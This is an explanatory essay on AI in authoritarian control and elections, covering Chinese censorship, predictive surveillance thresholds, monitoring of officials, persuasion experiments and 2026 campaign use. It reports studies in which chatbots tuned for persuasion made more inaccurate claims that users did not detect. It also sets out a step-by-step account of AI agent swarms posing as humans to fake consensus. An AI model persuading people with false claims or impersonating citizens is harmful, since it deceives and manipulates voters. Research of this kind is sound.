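Authoritarian governments know that fear makes people withhold information, and they have ways to limit the damage. Farrell mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) analysed millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services, collected before the censors could remove any. They found that the censors tolerated criticism of the government but targeted posts that could lead to collective action.

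This policy of tolerance leaves many posts online for the government to read. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests, strikes or explicit allegations of corruption. They conclude that social media are effective for monitoring officials. Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect such tolerance to be harder to maintain now that Beijing puts more emphasis on social harmony and on protecting senior officials.

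AI could make the compromise easier to run. A government could use software to read every complaint, pass the useful ones to a ministry and hide only the calls to gather. This works as long as people keep complaining, and they may stop if their posts vanish or the police visit them.

Another reader of Farrell's essay doubted that the Chinese government needs good data on public opinion at all, because reports from local officials and informants have been good enough to keep the Communist Party in power since 1949. That is a fair point about the party's survival, but its bad information was still catastrophic for the people it governed. During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and tens of millions of people starved.

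### What Chinese censors do in practice

A more recent assessment is *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay by Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it in March 2026, but the views are Law's own.

He begins with a case where the censors succeeded. At a military parade in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media filled with comments, which the authorities soon suppressed. One WeChat user sent a colleague a private joke about immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

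Law still thinks that the shortage of honest data limits what these systems can do. Users invent puns, homophones and euphemisms faster than the software learns them. Foreign posts help only partly, because people inside China write about politics differently from people on X, and foreign workers often lack the cultural knowledge to label coded posts. Law therefore trusts outside data less than Farrell does, but their accounts are compatible, because a model can improve a lot and still miss much of what Chinese users write.

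Chinese platforms screen posts with software but still employ human censors to judge ambiguous cases. Leaked documents on the surveillance systems that China exports describe a similar arrangement, with analysts reviewing the software's alerts and adjusting its sensitivity. Law says it is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper overall. One Taiwanese estimate put China's domestic security spending in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law expects the greatest strain during unrest, when the software misclassifies new slogans and the staff have too many posts to review.

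Law writes partly to encourage other dissidents, and the immortality joke suggests he may be too hopeful. Once the authorities knew which subject to suppress, the software could apparently reach even a private chat. The weakness he describes lasts only until somebody tells the system what to look for, although that may be long enough in a fast-moving protest.

### Why there is no safe place to set the alarm

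Even with honest data, a government that uses a system to predict who will cause trouble has to choose a decision threshold, the suspicion score above which the system flags a person. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that every choice of threshold creates a political problem, because a low threshold flags many innocent people and a high one misses real opponents.

The trouble arises because organisers are rare. Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens with a low and a high threshold.

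| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers flagged | 99% | 60% |
| Share of everyone else flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers found | 990 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 400 |
| Other people flagged | about 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an organiser | about 1% | about 38% |

With the low threshold, the detector classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. It flags 1 per cent of the 9,999,000 innocent people, which is about a hundred times as many as the 99 per cent of the 1,000 organisers it flags. With the high threshold, the police have a list they can work through, but 400 organisers remain free and may believe they are safe.

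*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* claims that better AI cannot solve this problem, which is too strong if it means that the errors must stay this large. A detector that still caught 99 per cent of organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of everyone else would produce a list of 990 organisers and about 1,000 others. A second test could also help. If it were as accurate as the low-threshold detector and made unrelated mistakes, applying it to everyone on that detector's list would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 others. In practice, the second test would probably rely on much of the same data and repeat many of the same mistakes. The police could also investigate everyone on the low-threshold detector's list by hand. At an hour per person, 100 officers would need about six months, by which time many of the organisers would have changed their plans.

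That last difficulty is harder to fix with better engineering. Once people learn which signals attract attention, they leave their phones at home, switch to coded language or meet in person, and the detector has to be retrained on behaviour that is already out of date. These changes matter less for recognising known people, which may be why face recognition seems to reduce local protests even though predicting dissent remains difficult.

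How much the errors harm a government depends on how many people they affect. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing a single threat. She expects a backlash only when the errors affect a large share of the population, as the covid lockdowns did in 2022. Roberts adds that more accurate systems might provoke less anger and so strengthen surveillance. A government that flags 1 per cent of its people may be safe from them if the other 99 per cent notice only a fall in street crime.

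*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls China's Covid lockdowns an example of threshold whiplash, in which a government tightens control, provokes anger and abruptly loosens it. A health-code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel. Some people got red codes and went into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, so a red code no longer reliably meant a risk of infection. That December, after protests in several cities, Beijing suddenly dropped most of its restrictions. The economic cost of the lockdowns also pushed the government to change course, so the episode is only loose evidence about predictive software, though it does show how quickly officials can corrupt a measure once it gives them power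 over people.

### What a government loses when officials cannot refuse

Governments can also use these tools to watch their own staff. Nagawa (2026), a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants are a neglected source of resilience in a democracy. They can delay a harmful order, leak it or refuse to carry it out, partly because politicians cannot see everything they do or think. AI can merge records once held in separate systems, which lets a leader identify and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants to update the laws that protect officials' independence.

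Her main concern is abuse of power, but delay, leaks and refusal also carry information. A delay may mean that an order is unworkable, a leak may reveal what a department has hidden from its minister, and a refusal, whether by officials or soldiers, may be a sign that an order is illegal.

Suppose a ministry decides to stop paying benefits to anyone without a digital identity card. One regional office delays the order for a month. The minister asks why, and learns that 8,000 claimants live in villages where nobody issues the cards. Now suppose that software tracks how quickly each office carries out its orders and reports slow ones as disloyal. The office stops the payments on the first day, and the minister sees only full compliance. Officials who fear the software will also write more careful emails and more cheerful reports. Preference falsification, where people hide their real views,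 then occurs among the government's own staff, whom it relies on to tell it about everyone else.

There is also a serious case for watching officials closely. They can use the same freedom to take bribes, protect friends or block a policy that voters have chosen. An official may delay a permit because the plan is dangerous or because the applicant has not paid a bribe. Leaks can help a faction as easily as the public. Wuhan's officials were able to hide an epidemic because Beijing could not see what they were doing, and better monitoring of hospitals might have exposed them sooner.

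But Wuhan also supports Nagawa's side. The local authorities punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of an illness like SARS. Beijing might have learned of the outbreak earlier if it had known more about the local leaders, or if those leaders had held less power over Li.

This suggests that what a government monitors matters as much as how much it monitors. An auditor who checks payments and hospital admissions can detect theft or a cover-up without knowing anyone's politics. A system that combines officials' messages, contacts and working speed to estimate their loyalty will catch some thieves too, but it will also frighten the people who would have reported them. It cannot easily tell the two groups apart, because the records show the same delayed file whether an honest official is stalling a bad order or a corrupt one is waiting for a bribe.

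## How far can an AI change someone's political views in conversation?

Surveillance helps a government find its opponents, but a government that could also change people's minds would have fewer of them. In experiments, talking to an AI system for about ten minutes has moved people's views on policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and Americans' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points. Most of the change disappears within months.

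### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support building more prisons. They recruit 2,000 people through a website that pays for survey answers, and ask each person to rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The average is 45. They then split the people at random into two groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for more prisons. The other, the control group, talks to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cooking. Everyone then rates the idea again. If the average is now 56 in the first group and 47 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 9 points.

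Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed all 11 points of change to the chatbot. People's answers also drift for other reasons, such as having thought about the question twice. The random split makes the groups alike on average in age, party and stubbornness, so these traits can't explain the gap between them. A month later, the researchers ask both groups again. If the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 3, a third of the effect has lasted.

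Some studies compare two chatbots that argue for opposite sides, with no neutral group. If one moves people an average of 2 points towards a candidate and the other moves them 2 points away, the gap is 4 points, twice the effect of either chatbot.

### The main experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about hundreds of political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) covers real contests: the 2024 US presidential race, a Massachusetts ballot on legalising psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on short debates in which some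 debaters received personal details about their opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers.

| Study | People and models | Subject | Average effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | More than 91,000 conversations, 19 models | 707 UK political issues | 9.4 points | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
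| Lin and colleagues, US election | More than 2,300 Americans | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 people, GPT-4 | 30 US debate topics | 0.36 points more than a human debater on a five-point scale, if GPT-4 had personal details | No follow-up |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, six models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Ten UK policies, then a charity donation | About 13 points on policies | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

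The US election figures come from Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the *Nature* paper. They add that the effect reached double digits in the Massachusetts ballot on psychedelics. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so a chatbot would be more likely to tell them something new. The effect was also larger in Canada and Poland, where the share of people who said they would vote for a given candidate differed by 6 to 10 percentage points depending on which side the chatbot took, compared with 2 to 3 points in the United States.

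Salvi and colleagues gave each side about ten minutes to open, rebut and conclude. In debates where one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than the human 64 per cent of the time. Without those details, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. The paper first reported that the details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this result came from a calculation error. After the correction, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is not statistically significant, so we can't tell from this experiment whether personal information helps.

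The 2026 contest gave the human experts a lot of help. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary survey-takers and 6.9 for canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they reached 9.7 points, though the improvement was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two rounds could be shown to beat the AI's average.

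When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where nobody can say 300 words at once, but all of these conversations were in writing.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

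The 2025 *Science* study varied one feature of the AI at a time, which lets us compare the effect of each feature. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that differed in their later training | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
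| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, on open models | 2.3 |
| The same software on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

#### Factual claims

Telling the AI to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or begin by listening sympathetically. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across all their versions of the AI, and 75 per cent across the commercial models.

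The contest with human experts suggests the same. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People then rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. It is also unclear why more claims would make the AI more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

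When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts, its effect on intended votes for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. But the same instruction made no clear difference to intended votes for his rival Mark Carney or for either of the Polish candidates.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the fact-based instructions from the *Science* study and found that they did not make the models more persuasive overall. In their first experiment, the instructions cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13 and slightly increased the effects of the other three models. The number of claims an AI makes is probably the best single explanation of its persuasiveness, but telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

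#### Training for persuasion

After training a model on huge amounts of text, developers train it further to make it useful in conversation. This later training affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from making a model a hundred times larger.

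Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models directly for persuasion. They used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to move the person most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

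This makes it harder for a central government to monopolise persuasive AI, since an opposition party could run the small model on a laptop. The party would still need to get people to talk to the model, whereas Tarvia's government had an app that most adults used every day.

#### Size

Across all the models in the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. There was no such link among the commercial models, probably because their developers had trained them in such different ways. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that, for single messages, the gains in persuasion shrink as models get larger.

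#### Personal information

Personalisation here means giving the AI facts about the person before the conversation. Hackenburg's team gave it people's original opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. Personalisation never added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the much larger *Science* study.

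So far there is little sign that a government's surveillance files would make its chatbots much more persuasive. A chatbot can already respond to whatever a person tells it. But the experiments used only short profiles, and a state that has read someone's messages for ten years might know which arguments or threats would move them.

### More persuasive and less accurate

To check the AI's facts, Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and a second, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy. The second model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims more accurate than not.

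The changes that made the AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The software that picked the most persuasive reply reduced the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

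The study's most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. With these combinations, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average combination.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

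Unfortunately, listeners don't seem to notice false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less so, which suggests that better models may reduce the problem. But if Tarvia's app wrongly told users that the grain depots were full, few would be able to tell from the conversation.

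Vargiu and Nai report that, in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

### What a shift of a few points means

A 3-point shift is tiny for one person. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 still dislikes the candidate and will almost certainly vote the same way.

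The same average shift can also come from very different individual changes. If 100 people all move by 3 points, only those who were already near the middle change sides. If 6 people move by 50 points and the other 94 don't move, the average is still 3, but as many as 6 people may change sides. In the 2026 contest, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. An average shift of 13 points could produce the AI result if many of the opponents started close to the middle.

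The effect on an election depends on how many people change their vote, which Lin and colleagues asked about directly. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the conversation. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

In an election with 10 million voters, a candidate who leads by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 is ahead by 100,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the trailing candidate narrows the gap by two votes, so just over 50,000 switches would reverse the result. If 2 in every 100 conversations produce a switch, the trailing side's chatbot would need to talk to about 2.5 million people, or 7.5 million if two-thirds of the switchers change back before polling day. An undecided voter persuaded to back the trailing candidate narrows the gap by only one vote.

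A small effect that makes little difference to nearly everyone who talks to the chatbot can therefore still decide a close vote, if enough people talk to it and the other side doesn't use a chatbot in the same way.

### Changing what people do

Answering a survey question takes little effort, and people may act differently from how they answer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can change what people do, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

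The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy, which combined all the others, raised it by 23.7 points. With only 15 versions in the first experiment and 8 in the second, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link between opinion and action. But the two effects also appeared in mostly different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

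The 2026 contest ended with a similar test, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are real actions, but they are easy, and people could take them within minutes of the conversation. Voters usually cast their ballots weeks after talking to a chatbot, which gives them time to forget what it told them.

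### Would it work outside a paid survey?

All four of the main studies took place online, and the largest relied on people who earn money by answering surveys. These participants agreed to take part and mostly stayed to the end, whereas many citizens would quit after the first message about housing policy. People who would never sign up for such a study may also be easier or harder to persuade.

The same few researchers wrote several of these papers, so work by other groups is especially useful. Chen, Kalla and Le at Yale ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The first tested support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. This supports the finding that chatbots can change political views, but the comparison with the video is uneven,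 because the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

An AI's persuasiveness may depend on who people think they are talking to. Participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). In the 2026 contest, nobody told people whether their partner was human. Neither situation is quite like talking to a government app. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive if they saw it as politically biased. A government that people distrust might therefore persuade fewer of them than a company that seems neutral.

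We also can't learn much from the experiments about the effect of talking to the same AI for years, as Tarvia's citizens do. Suppose that one conversation moves someone by 10 points and that two-thirds of the effect fades each month. If a monthly conversation always adds another 10 points, the shift right after each one levels off at about 15. With weekly conversations, it levels off at more than 40. A shift that large is hard to believe, because the second conversation about prisons will probably add less than the first, and the twentieth may only annoy people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

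## What could AI persuasion do to election campaigns?

AI has made some campaign material much cheaper to produce, and American campaigns used a lot of it in 2026, but no one yet has a good estimate of how many votes it changed. The conversation experiments can't provide one, because in a real campaign the other side responds. The larger danger is that a government could reach voters where its opponents can't reply.

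### What campaigns are for

Campaigns tell voters what the candidates have done and what they plan to do. They also expose these claims to rivals and reporters, who have good reason to look for false ones. And for a few weeks people listen to challengers who hold no office, so the government runs a real risk of losing.

Campaign debate works best when rivals can see what a party says. Suppose Tarvia's governing party promises farmers a higher price for grain and city families cheaper bread. If it did so on television, the opposition would ask who pays the difference. But if the government's assistant app makes these promises in private conversations, each voter hears only the one that suits them, and the opposition can't rebut either because it hasn't seen them.

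Fake supporters do a different kind of damage by making a claim look more widely believed, since people judge a claim partly by how many others believe it. If 20 of the 200 people in a town's online forum suspect that the election commission is crooked, the other 180 may dismiss them as cranks. If 60 fake members then join and agree with the 20, the share who appear suspicious rises from 10 to 31 per cent. A reporter who debunks the claim now seems to be contradicting almost a third of the forum, even though nobody has produced new evidence.

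AI persuasion hurts challengers most when the incumbent controls data or platforms. A government knows from its tax and benefit records who has just lost a job or had a child, and its rivals don't. If it also runs the main app, or can pressure the companies that run social networks, it can limit how many people see a challenger's videos without banning any of them. The challenger and her donors may then conclude that voters aren't interested.

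### How a swarm of fake people could work

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument about fake supporters. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a script, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly.

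A swarm could affect an election in roughly these steps:

1. The operator maps online communities and places personas in each, using its slang and concerns.
2. The personas take part for months, until other members treat them as regulars.
3. They make the same claim in many communities, worded differently in each, and like one another's posts.
4. People take the apparent agreement of unconnected strangers as evidence, and some repeat the claim themselves.
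5. The agents track which versions spread, and drop the rest.
6. If the claim is about courts or the election commission, trust in them falls, and it becomes easier to justify postponing an election or rejecting its result.

If a thousand people estimate something independently, many of their errors cancel out, so their average can be better than an expert's guess. A thousand personas run by one operator provide no more information than that operator has, but readers count them as a thousand opinions.

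Swarms could also drive people out of public life. Thousands of personas could send tailored abuse to a candidate or reporter, who might withdraw before anyone had shown that the abuse was coordinated.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They assume that personas can pass as human for months, that platforms reward coordinated posting and rarely check who is behind an account, and that people follow what looks like the majority. Their argument would be weaker if platforms verified accounts better, or if people relied more on small groups and on news outlets with a reputation to lose. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act if fake users drive real ones away, though the researchers expect them to limit the problem rather than eliminate it.

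Earlier influence operations give some reason to doubt that AI persuasion would have much effect on campaigns. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these results partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove. That is plausible, but making fake accounts cheaper to run wouldn't necessarily get their posts to more people.

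A recent case has some features of a swarm. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation, which OpenAI said it had stopped, in which Iranian operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Some legitimate outlets published them. The reporters had lasting identities, but humans ran the operation and used ChatGPT to write the biographies and articles.

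### Why a government might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a government that has no rival and can change opinion cheaply tends to push opinion towards an even split, rather than making everyone agree with it.

In each period of the model, the government wants one of two policies, such as high or low tariffs, depending on circumstances. It wants high tariffs with probability *π*. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it, and it gains a benefit *H* if it gets the policy it wants. It can also change the share of people who support high tariffs from *p* to *p′*, at a cost *c*(*p′* − *p*). This cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by 10 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 5.

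Suppose that *H* is 100 and that moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*². The government wants high tariffs this year, and 58 per cent of people agree, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will want low tariffs next year. If it leaves opinion alone this year, it would then have to pay 64 (8²) to bring support for high tariffs down to 50 per cent, an expected cost of 32. If it moves support to 55 per cent now, it pays 9 this year and has a 50 per cent chance of paying 25 next year, for an expected total of 21.5. So the government pays to weaken support for its own current policy, because a more evenly divided public is cheaper to win over to the opposite policy. As persuasion gets cheaper, the government moves the public towards an even split faster.

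The calculation changes if two parties with opposite aims take turns in office. An evenly divided public is then a risk for the current government, because the next one can win it over at almost no cost. With the same numbers, the rival would be willing to shift opinion by up to 10 points, since the cost of 10² equals the benefit of 100. The current government therefore has a reason to push support for its policy to 60 per cent, where a reversal is no longer worth the cost. Kunievsky calls this position a semi-lock.

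If persuasion became four times cheaper, the rival would pay for a shift of 20 points, and the semi-lock would move to 70 per cent. If it became more than 25 times cheaper, even a unanimous public would offer no protection against the rival. In Kunievsky's simulations of longer contests, both parties then return to keeping the public evenly divided. With two parties, cheaper persuasion can therefore unite or divide the public.

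These results depend on several assumptions. The government has reason to keep the public divided only because it doesn't know what it will want next year, and it needs to persuade people only because it can't ignore the majority. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the government leaves it, whereas most of the change in the conversation experiments disappeared within months. If holding support at 70 per cent took continual persuasion, the government might not bother.

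The model also leaves out the campaign. Only the party in office can change opinion, and the parties alternate in power automatically, however popular they are. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether Tarvia's government could win a third term through persuasion. "Polarised" here means only evenly divided, not hostile.

Still, the model is a useful correction to Kokotajlo's expectation that better persuasion tools would produce more uniform ideologies. It also suggests a way for a government to lose touch with its citizens. Ministers who have paid for a majority can learn little from it about whether the policy is working.

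### What happened between 2024 and 2026

Reports on AI in elections often confuse use (what a campaign makes or spends), reach (how many people see or hear the material) and effect (how many vote differently as a result). Most available figures measure use.

#### The New Hampshire robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice told people to save their vote for November. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and an acquaintance made the recording for only $150. Kramer chose a local caller number because he thought people would be more likely to answer.

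The calling company placed 9,581 calls, and Kramer said he had sent the message to 5,000 people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an estimate of 25,000 voters, which matches the number of calls he first asked for. There is no good estimate of how many people listened or how many stayed at home as a result. According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denied that the calls reduced turnout, and Biden won by a wide margin even though his supporters had to write in his name, so any effect was evidently too small to change the winner.

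The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to a settlement. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

Rebuttal worked quickly in this case. The White House said the next day that the call was fake, and reporters could quote the call because everyone had received the same recording. If an AI had held a different conversation with each voter, reporters would have had no single message to expose.

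#### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 such adverts by early September 2026, costing just under $80 million. By 11 October the group had found 220, costing $137 million. More than 70 per cent of these carried no AI disclaimer, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

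The group finds these adverts through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it misses adverts if nobody notices that they use AI. The totals also include adverts that use AI only for minor footage, such as a handshake. They are small compared with ordinary campaign spending. In the fortnight to 11 October alone, the two sides spent $463 million on adverts in Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026).

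The final estimate of spending on AI-generated political ads was at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of this supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The title's claim that the ads didn't sway voters is based on campaign strategists' judgement rather than a measurement. There was no control group, so nobody can tell whether the Republicans would have done better or worse without AI.

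Election results are weak evidence of whether AI adverts work, as the Texas Senate race shows. In the Republican primary, an advert supporting Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated Senator John Cornyn, his opponent, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. He then lost the general election to James Talarico, whom his side had attacked with several deepfakes.

A study by a New York University centre suggests that such adverts are better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing voters' choice of candidate, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). This would fit the petition experiment, where most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

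The midterm adverts were also public, so their targets could answer them. Senator Jon Ossoff demanded the removal of a video that showed him in a beauty salon, and Talarico began ending his own adverts with "Made by humans, not A.I." We can therefore learn something about cheap video from the midterms, but very little about private persuasion.

#### Voters who ask a chatbot

Private conversations with AI about elections are already common. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary, but only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*, 2026).

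Campaigners have begun to pay attention to what chatbots say about politics. A group on the left now sells or offers tools that track what chatbots tell people about candidates and suggest ways to change it, and one on the right studies which sources the chatbots cite. Schroeder and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which propagandists fill the web with articles for AI developers to collect as training data. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network appears to do this already, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

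The chatbots themselves offer voters some protection. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular ones in 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

### Why AI might change few votes

Voters ignore most political messages. One man who had seen AI adverts in 2026 told KPBS that he remembered thinking they were fake but could not recall any details. Inattention limits an advert that interrupts a football match more than it limits an assistant that people open to file a tax return. But users can still skip the political parts, and may abandon an app that keeps bringing up politics.

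Partisanship also protects voters from persuasion, but more in some votes than in others. In the conversation experiments, chatbots had much less effect on the choice between Harris and Trump than on a ballot measure about psychedelics. Party loyalty gives voters less guidance on single-issue ballot measures and in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

There is some evidence that AI helps poorly funded challengers. An advertising producer quoted by IBTimes UK said a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now cost $200,000. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, thinks AI gives candidates with small budgets a chance to get attention, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* gives the example of Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat who used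 AI avatars heavily and beat Biden in the 2024 American Samoa primary. Outside elections, Kenyan protesters built chatbots that year to explain an unpopular finance bill.

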